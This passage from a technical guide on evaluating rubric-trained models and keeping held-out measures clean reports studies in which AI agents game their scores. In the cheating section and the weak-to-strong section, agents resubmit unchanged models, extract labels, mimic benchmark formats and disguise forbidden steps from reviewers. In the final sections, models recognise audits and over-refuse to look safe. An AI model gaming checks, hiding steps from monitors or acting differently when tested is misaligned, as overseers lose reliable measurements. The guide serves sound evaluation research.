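A stronger training judge reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### How well the reversal holds up

HealthBench results appear to contradict those from the judges without the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316. Physicians wrote the benchmark's criteria, and the policy never trained on them. But 76.1% of their weight rewards inclusion, a weakness the training rubric shares, so a policy that has learned to include more will tend to gain on HealthBench too. Arena-Hard similarly shared a weakness with the gold judge in the Meta and Yale test.

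Longer answers probably helped as well. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) corrects for length on HealthBench Hard, a subset of the original benchmark, and on the newer HealthBench Professional. The correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every character below it. On HealthBench Hard, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were almost level before the correction (38.3 and 38.6) and 9 points apart after it (32.0 and 41.2). In the Scale AI experiment, answers to HealthBench prompts grew by about 1,380 characters, and scores on those prompts rose by about 0.10. For that much added length, the HealthBench Hard correction would subtract 0.11 and the HealthBench Professional correction 0.04. Neither correction was designed for the full original benchmark, so this only shows that length could account for much of the gain.

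A fall on HealthBench is harder to dismiss than a rise. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and ended at 0.277, although answers to the training questions grew even longer than with the strong judge. A policy that writes more and still scores lower on a benchmark that favors answers that include more has probably become worse.

The instructions for judging without a rubric are also a problem, because they can favor shorter answers. Judges had to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also had to base the correctness rating on the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims has one error and an answer with 30 has three, so the longer answer gets a lower rating for the same accuracy per claim. This may have happened here, since answers that met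 more inclusion criteria tended to contain more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20) but not a larger share of them (−0.01). The comparison therefore replaced the rubric with another set of preferences, which may explain part of the reversal. However, more false claims can still be worse for a patient, even at the same error rate.

No human experts compared the two models' answers overall. The experts' labels covered individual criteria, and each configuration had only one training run.

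#### A second test

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison with Qwen3 models in four domains, using two judges from different families and no rubric. The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge preferred the original model, leaving out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

| Domain | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
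| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The reversal in medicine held up. In writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained model, so training against a rubric doesn't always make answers worse. In science, the judges gave opposite results on the same answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the padding. When it graded one criterion at a time, almost none of the trained model's answers that it had preferred passed a test for redundancy, compared with 35% to 42% of the original model's. It still rated the fuller answers higher, but GPT-5.6-luna did not. A third model could break the tie, but only someone who knows what users need can decide how much completeness should count.

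The study also tested the medical rubrics more cleanly by changing the criteria while keeping the same judge and model, so a change of judge can't explain the difference in results. On HealthBench's criteria for individual prompts, the trained 4B model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a judge from the training judge's family scored the second set, the fall was only 8 points, which shows that a stricter layer can make serious damage look minor if it is too similar to the layer below.

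Some of the loss came from how the rubric added up its points. Under a plain sum, a policy can offset missing the key decision with easy points elsewhere. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only if a whole group of related criteria held, the score on the second set rose from 26.0 to 34.9. That recovers about a third of the loss, so changing how points are combined is worth trying as well as adding missing criteria.

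### A signal from the policy itself

Running a frontier judge at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, the *self-internalization gap*. It measures how much the policy's writing changes when it is given the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten answers to each prompt.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to those answers with the rubric in view.
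3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same answers.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

The gap is normally negative. A gap of −0.3 means that a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^−0.3). As the gap approaches zero, the policy is learning to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, the candidate score kept rising until about the end of training, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Answer length doesn't explain the signal, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

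The signal is seriously limited because it only measures movement toward the rubric. In both runs with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the judges without a rubric rated the trained model below the original. A tester can use the signal to notice when training with a weak judge has stopped moving the policy toward the rubric, but not to find faults in the rubric.

The signal also works only if the answers written with the rubric in view stay good. The researchers confirmed this by having the panel grade such answers in the two weak-judge runs, so the method still relies partly on outside judges. High correlations within four runs are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise early and then level off will correlate. The signal is best used to choose checkpoints for a more expensive evaluation.

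### What to do when layers disagree

Before the run, the tester should decide which conclusions each layer can be used to support. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to believe whichever layer gives the better result. The table covers cases where the candidate score has risen.

| Gold measure, with the rubric | Stricter measure, without it | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat or down | Down | The training judge makes exploitable errors | Reject the candidate metric at this level of pressure |
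| Up | Down | The rubric is faulty, or the stricter judges dislike something users want | Compare the dimensions, then ask experts |
| Flat or down | Up or flat | Answers appeal to judges but miss required content, or the rubric is outdated | Read the rejected criteria, and don't count the gain yet |
| Up | Judges split | The judges value different qualities | Ask experts who know the users' needs |
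| Up | Up | The gain is real, or all the judges share an error | Check known answers and a small expert sample |

The stricter measure shouldn't automatically override the first when they disagree. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, a policy that had learned to use words a judge favored scored 44.4 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after clean training. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers, the two policies scored about the same (10.5 and 10.6), so the overall comparison didn't show the loss that HealthBench's rubric did.

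If the training judge and the panel disagree, the tester should read a random sample of the disputed criteria before deciding which is wrong. Criteria are usually specific enough for a careful reader to tell which is right, and reading 50 of them may take only a few hours. If the training judge is right in half of these cases, the panel is not a stricter measure.

If the dispute is about the rubric, the tester should break the scores down by dimension. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that quality can fall on some dimensions of a rubric while the total score rises. The paper separates dimensions the rubric covers unevenly from dimensions it leaves out. If quality has fallen on a covered dimension, the tester can change its weight or how the points combine. If quality has fallen on something the rubric never mentions, the rubric needs a new criterion.

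The tester can try a repaired rubric on edited answers before training again. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than the roughly 1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. Under a repaired rubric, deleting key advice should change the reward more than naming an item without discussing it.

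#### When to pay for experts

Human experts are worth the cost when the disagreement would change the decision and reading the disputed criteria can't resolve it. The reversal in medicine is a good example, and settling it would take few comparisons because the claimed difference is so large. Suppose medical experts really would prefer the original model on 78% of prompts, and each expert is right about as often as those in GDPval (82% of the time). They would then choose the original in about 68% of comparisons, and roughly 60 comparisons would give an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

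The comparisons should be blind. They should include prompts where the layers agree as well as prompts where they disagree, since the judges may all be wrong even when they agree. Experts should not see the rubric or any instructions that favor short answers. The tester can ask them separately about errors, missing content and length to find out what needs fixing.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) layered their measures in this way for research plans in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*. The policy trained on grades from a frozen copy of its starting model. After about step 120, scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge, no longer confirmed the gains, so they chose the checkpoint at step 100. Finally, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons.

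The experts also found a weakness, preferring the trained model's plans in only 36% of comparisons on feasibility and 44% on clarity. Claude had already marked the plans down for cost and effort during training, so this weakness was visible in the measure below the experts. But a panel of three frontier models agreed only weakly with the experts on individual items (a kappa of 0.30) and could not have replaced them. A 750-word limit on the plans may explain why this training didn't produce the bloated answers seen in medicine.

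Experts' time may be more useful if they help write the rubric. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a study in which human-written rubrics were about 27 percentage points more accurate than model-written ones with the same judge. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes work at the investment firm Vanguard in which experts graded about 100 rewritten search queries and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into a four-criterion rubric, then checked before training that a judge using it ranked good and bad queries as the experts had. They ran this check on the same queries the rubric came from, so a tester who copies the method should set aside about 30 graded examples for the check.

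Experts can't foresee everything a policy will learn to do, so the rubric may need new criteria during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports that adding such criteria to human-written rubrics raised the win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an LLM judge, from 46.4% to 55.0%. With a correction for length, it rose only from 28.0% to 31.5%. A tester who changes the rubric partway through should rescore the earlier checkpoints with the new version, or their scores won't be comparable with later ones.

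Developers of the most capable models may need experts much earlier. Goel and colleagues note that a developer training a frontier model would also need human experts to choose checkpoints, because no stronger model would exist to do it. A tester without a stronger model can still make a layer stricter by giving the judge and the experts something the policy lacked, such as the source documents, a way to run the code or more time.

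## Holding gold measures out of the optimization

A gold measure loses some of its value whenever someone uses it to make a choice. When Goel and colleagues picked a checkpoint by its scores from Claude Sonnet 4, those scores became slightly biased in that checkpoint's favor. The experts' later comparison was a fairer test because it was not used to make the choice. A *held-out measure* is one that is not used in training or in choosing between methods.

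### What a tester can hold out

A final test can use test items, graders or a kind of measurement that the optimization didn't use, or it can use real-world results.

| What is new in the final test | Errors it can expose | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Memorized answers, tricks that work only on particular items, lucky scores | The grader's biases, and shortcuts that run through the whole dataset |
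| Graders | Mistakes that only the first grader makes | Mistakes that both graders make |
| Kind of measurement, such as a long conversation instead of single questions | Gains that depend on the format or the scoring method | Faults that neither format brings out |
| Real-world results | Gains that exist only in graders' opinions | Harm that is rare, slow to appear or hard to trace to an answer |

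New test items take the least effort of these, but testers easily overrate them. Suppose an LLM judge gives 10 extra points for a confident tone, and the policy has learned to sound confident about everything. The same judge will also give those 10 points on 1,000 new prompts, so the gain seems to generalize. Only a grader without this bias, or a check against known answers, would reveal the bias.

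Results from real users aren't automatically independent of the optimization either. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update, for example, counted the same kind of rating that was used as a reward in training.

### A hidden benchmark and a final audit

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used several of these holdouts together. In the study, AI agents searched for training methods that would fix ten faults in small open-weight models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents tried 150 to 220 methods for most faults.

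The study gave its measures different jobs.

- Three to five benchmarks per fault, or separate parts of one benchmark, produced the score that the agents optimized.
- One hidden benchmark per fault helped the researchers choose among the leading methods.
- Petri, an automated audit, was the final test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios, talked to the model for one, three or five turns, and rated the model's worst behavior from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

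The researchers also applied each chosen method to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Because the hidden benchmark influenced the choice of method, only the Petri audits were fully held out. Chen and colleagues likewise call the hidden benchmark a validation set and Petri the test. They also report how the top method on the leaderboard did on the hidden benchmark. That result is uncontaminated, because the hidden benchmark had no influence on the leaderboard.

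The hidden benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the optimized benchmarks in a different setting. A fix for a model that lies under pressure may not help one that follows an instruction to lie, because the two have different problems. The difference in setting varied a lot between faults. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions planted in the material it processes, the hidden benchmark moved from plain text to agentic tool use. For power seeking, it only used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimizing, so it was mostly a test on new items.

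#### The score

For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed:

closed gap = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.4 and the trained one 0.7, with an optimum of 1, the method has closed 0.3/0.6, or half, of the gap. The agents optimized the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 0% of the gaps has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero. A method that closes 50% on all three gets 50% either way. The geometric mean therefore stops an agent from ignoring one benchmark and overfitting the others, but it doesn't protect against an error that all the benchmarks share.

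#### Checking the benchmarks first

Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. The labels had to be right, and the responses had to show the fault itself rather than a misunderstanding of the task. The benchmark also had to differ in subject, data source, scoring or form of interaction from the others for the same fault, and it had to run in about 30 minutes. They also required a baseline score between 0.05 and 0.9, since a model that scores near zero may be unable to do the task at all.

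This protocol is sensible, but the sample is small. If all 25 labels are right, up to 11% of the benchmark's labels could still be wrong at 95% confidence.

#### Results

The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The chosen methods kept their gains on the larger models, and under Petri they did better than the untrained model for almost every fault and conversation length. Overfitting to particular test items would not easily produce this pattern.

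The check on general ability was weaker. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on a test of knowledge, math or instruction-following was clearly below the untrained model's. With their sample sizes, a method could lose up to 11 to 13 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. A test used only to rule out significant harm needs enough items to detect that harm.

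For two faults, the researchers also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard, with 100 audits each.

| Fault | Untrained model | Lowest-ranked method | 10th percentile | Middle of the leaderboard | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues suggest that methods may have already gained all they can from the benchmarks, that small models may not be able to get much safer, or that the returns may only look flat on this scale. Luck may also be a reason, since some methods at the top of a long leaderboard are there because of lucky scores. Four methods per fault are too few to tell. The lowest-ranked deception method improved slightly on its benchmarks but did significantly worse under audit than no training.

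In another run, the audit results contradicted the benchmark results more directly. When the researchers allowed only methods that a judge considered novel, the best sycophancy method closed 34% of the gap on the benchmarks, compared with 23% without this rule. In the Petri audit, the novel method did worse than the ordinary one and barely better than the untrained model.

### When the agents optimized a single benchmark

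To find out whether the variety of benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team optimize a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%).

But on the hidden benchmark for this fault, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap. A tester who had held out only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalized very well. A single held-out benchmark covers only one of the situations that matter, and the tester may happen to choose one where the method does unusually well.

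The researchers repeated the experiment for jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark. On the three refusal benchmarks it had never seen, each team's winning method changed the score by an average of at most 0.03, with one score rising and two falling.

These teams also found that a model can easily look safe by refusing more requests. On two of the three benchmarks, the methods they rejected for refusing harmless requests closed far more of the gap than the methods they accepted (80.1% against 28.6%, and 95.2% against 43.1%). A new set of harmful requests wouldn't expose this fault, because a model that refuses everything would do well on those too. The held-out measure therefore has to include harmless requests.

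### Attempts to cheat

Chen and colleagues had Claude models read the record of every method the agents tried, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in 8 it disguised a forbidden step so that the automated reviewer would miss it. Some cases involved more than one of these. One lucky resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a method the researchers reported.

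The count includes only cheating that the monitors noticed. Separating the measures is a better safeguard, since luck on the optimized benchmarks doesn't carry over to a hidden one. To keep them separate without relying on the agents' cooperation, the researchers stored the hidden data under a different user account that the agents had no permission to read, and the evaluator returned only overall scores.

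### How independent the audits were

The Petri audits used different scenarios from the optimized benchmarks, and often a different format. They are less clearly independent in other ways, because the same researchers wrote the audit instructions and aimed them at the behavior that the benchmarks measured. If the researchers' idea of sycophancy left something out, it would be missing from both measures.

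The grader is also a concern because an agent might favor the kind of answer that a related judge scores highly. One Claude model designed the training methods, while another ran the audits and scored them. Language models also graded some of the benchmarks. The study limited this risk by forbidding agents to write training answers or copy them from a stronger model, so most methods trained the small models on their own outputs. Some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of a judge, so bias in a judge can't explain the gains on those.

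The audits are therefore good evidence against overfitting to the benchmarks, but weaker evidence against errors that language models share. A tester could strengthen the audits by having people grade a few hundred transcripts from before and after training, and by adding a judge from another developer.

Petri can also stop being a gold measure when its audit score is optimized directly. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues let twelve agents do this for a week on a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the check on refusals. The winner passed that check only because the lower end of its confidence interval exactly matched the limit. Such checks also become less reliable during a long search, because the search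 tends to find the model that is as close to the limit as possible.

They also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, again with Petri as the score. The result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent tried more than 50 solutions against the Petri audit, so the 65% is a candidate score that needs to be confirmed with a different gold measure.

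### Gaming or poor transfer

An earlier Anthropic study shows what can happen to a large gain outside the setting that produced it. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method recovered:

gap recovered = (method − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

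If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one could reach 80%, a method that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a dataset of chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions to the test set as often as they liked, so the 0.97 is not a clean test result. The researchers acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, one agent ran training with many random seeds, kept the luckiest result and built the next round on it. Agents also extracted labels by changing one answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours.

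The researchers then tried the best method on two datasets they had kept out of the search. It recovered 0.94 of the gap in math and 0.47 in coding. A second method worked in math but failed in coding. A third method had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. When they tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Either gaming or poor transfer can explain a fall like this. Gaming inflates the original score, so the gain was never as large as it looked. In poor transfer, the gain was real but depended on something the new setting lacks. A tester can distinguish them by scoring the method once on fresh items from the original source, with labels that no agent could have extracted. If the gain disappears on those items, gaming or luck produced it. If it survives there but disappears in the new setting, the method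 transfers poorly.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues give enough detail to partly explain these results. Stolen labels and lucky seeds from the chat dataset can't help in math, so the 0.94 is good evidence that the best method has a real effect. The researchers allowed some retuning for the new datasets, which may have raised the scores a little. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse in coding than in math, so its failure looks like poor transfer. The production result also looks like poor transfer, because the model barely preferred one answer over another, which gave the method little to correct the labels with. The researchers suspect that they asked for the model's preferences in the wrong way, and a better attempt might succeed.

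Shortcuts in the data are harder to classify. On the math dataset, agents learned that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding dataset, they learned to recognize which model had written a program and which models were usually right. These tricks also worked on the test questions from a different source or difficulty level, even though the method hadn't learned to judge whether a solution is correct. The tester has to find the shortcut and build a test where it fails, such as a set of problems where the most common answer is wrong.

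### How a held-out measure wears out

A held-out measure becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody cheats. When a tester keeps a change because the held-out score rose, that decision passes on a little information about the test items. Scores that nobody sees until the end, or that influence no decision, don't cause this problem.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* (2015) how quickly reusing a held-out set can make its results misleading. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no method could predict the labels better than chance. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier, and then tested it on the same held-out examples. The classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate,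 but its true accuracy was 50%.

A companion paper, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), bounds the damage from reusing a held-out set. If everything the tester has learned from the set can be written in k bits, the chance of a misleading result grows by a factor of at most 2^k. Suppose a test has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being badly wrong. After ten pass/fail answers, that chance is at most 1,024 in 100,000, or about 1%. A score with three decimal places carries about ten bits, so it can reveal as much as ten pass/fail answers. The bound is a worst case, and ordinary use usually does less damage, but it is a good reason to report selection results coarsely, for example as "better than the baseline" or "not better".

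#### Choosing the luckiest method

Much of a hidden benchmark's loss of reliability comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods get scores with independent random errors, the highest score is on average about 2.6 standard errors too high. On a benchmark with 200 pass/fail items and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 points, so the winner looks about 9 points better than it is. Choosing the best of three such methods on the same benchmark overstates the winner's score by only about 3 points. A hidden benchmark therefore stays reliable for longer if the tester uses it only on a short list of methods.

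In practice the bias is usually smaller. All the methods are scored on the same items, so their errors are partly shared. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias for 150 methods falls from about 9 points to between 6 and 7. The bias also falls if some methods really are better, because the highest score is then more likely to belong to a good one. If the methods' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and their errors are independent, the winner's score is only about 3 points too high.

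Chen and colleagues mention this bias when they compare their agents with people. The best agent method beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on. But the agents' score was the highest of about 150, and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Scoring each side's best method on fresh items would remove the first problem but not the second.

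#### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult a held-out set many times. The tester can examine the training data freely but can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout.

1. The tester submits a quantity to check, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. The program calculates its average on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the program adds a little random noise, it returns the training average.
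4. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with noise added.

In step 3 the tester learns almost nothing about the held-out items because, as *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains, the program essentially releases a result that doesn't involve them. The noise in step 4 hides the influence of any single item. This idea comes from differential privacy, which studies how to publish statistics without revealing individual records. The number of questions a tester can safely ask grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of failed checks grows no faster than the square of that size. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result, and its estimates were off by at most about 4 points.

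In a blog post also called *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) recommends a variant called the Ladder for competition leaderboards and notes that a company's internal benchmarks have the same problem. The Ladder reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best, so it doesn't reward small gains that come from luck.

These methods have two drawbacks for a typical stress test. First, the samples are too small. With 200 items in each set and a pass rate near 50%, the two averages would differ by more than 4 points about 42% of the time by chance alone, so the tester would soon use up the allowed failures. Second, the methods protect only against overfitting to the items. If the judge favors confident answers, it inflates both averages, so they still agree and Thresholdout does not detect the inflation.

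Researchers can also avoid the wear by fixing the whole analysis in advance. Dwork and colleagues consider this safe but too restrictive for exploratory research. A fixed analysis suits the last step of a stress test, because by then the tester has only one policy to compare with the baseline.

### Hidden tests with gaps

A measure that nobody has used before can still miss the fault. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested this with coding agents from three companies on 154 hard programming problems. The agents could see and edit most of the unit tests, which made cheating easy. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and ran them at the end.

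On clearly specified problems, three programs written by Claude Code passed every visible and hidden test without solving the problem in general. They relied on patterns in the test inputs, which the hidden tests shared because they came from the same collection. More hidden tests from that collection might not have exposed the failure. A tester would need inputs designed to break such a program, for instance large ones where the usual output is wrong.

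The hidden tests also raised false alarms about cheating. Across all problems, 14 programs passed the visible tests and failed a hidden one, but 4 of these were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The failures were real, so the hidden tests measured correctness accurately, but they were a poor guide to whether the agent had cheated.

LLM judges that read the code did better at that. On the clearly specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses. But the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of cheating or pattern-based solutions, and people mainly reviewed programs that an automated method had flagged. Gabor and colleagues also note that judges have done worse on larger software projects. Judges and tests still complement each other, since a judge can notice a suspicious method and a test can catch an error in code that looks correct.

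Models can also recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, new items, graders and formats may all give the same overly favorable result.

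Researchers often don't know how much better a model behaves when it recognizes an audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that this awareness influenced a choice in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for one model, and that the company gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect. When Chen and colleagues optimized against Petri, they rejected any model that showed more signs of recognizing the audit than its starting version did. This catches recognition that appears in the conversation but misses recognition the model doesn't express.

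### Dividing the measures

Before optimization starts, the tester should assign every available measure to one of four uses.

| Use | What to put there | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The candidate metric, with several different benchmarks if possible | The optimizer, at every step |
| Selection | A hidden benchmark in a new setting, with harmless cases as well as harmful ones | The tester, for a short list of two or three policies |
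| Final test | The most trusted graders, a different kind of measurement and some known answers | The tester, once, after choosing the policy and fixing the analysis |
| Reserve | Unused items and graders of the same quality as the final test | Nobody, unless the final test has influenced a decision |

The best measure belongs in the final test, even though it would also improve selection. Using a mediocre measure for selection may lead to a slightly worse policy, which is less serious than the false conclusion about the policy that could result from using one in the final test.

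Suppose a tester can collect 1,000 trusted labels and wants to detect a gain of 10 points. If optimization turns 18% of the answers from wrong to right and 8% from right to wrong, the final test needs about 200 prompts, or 400 labels for the two policies. A reserve of the same size takes another 400, which leaves 200 for selection. The reserve prompts can stay sealed and unlabeled until the tester needs them.

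If the policy fails the final test and the tester changes the training because of the result, that test has become a selection measure. The reserve then becomes the final test, and the tester has to collect a new reserve before trying again. The tester can identify when a test has become a selection measure by keeping a written log of every look at a held-out measure and the decision that followed. If automated agents do the optimization, access controls should limit them to the training measures, and the final test should run on a system they can't query.
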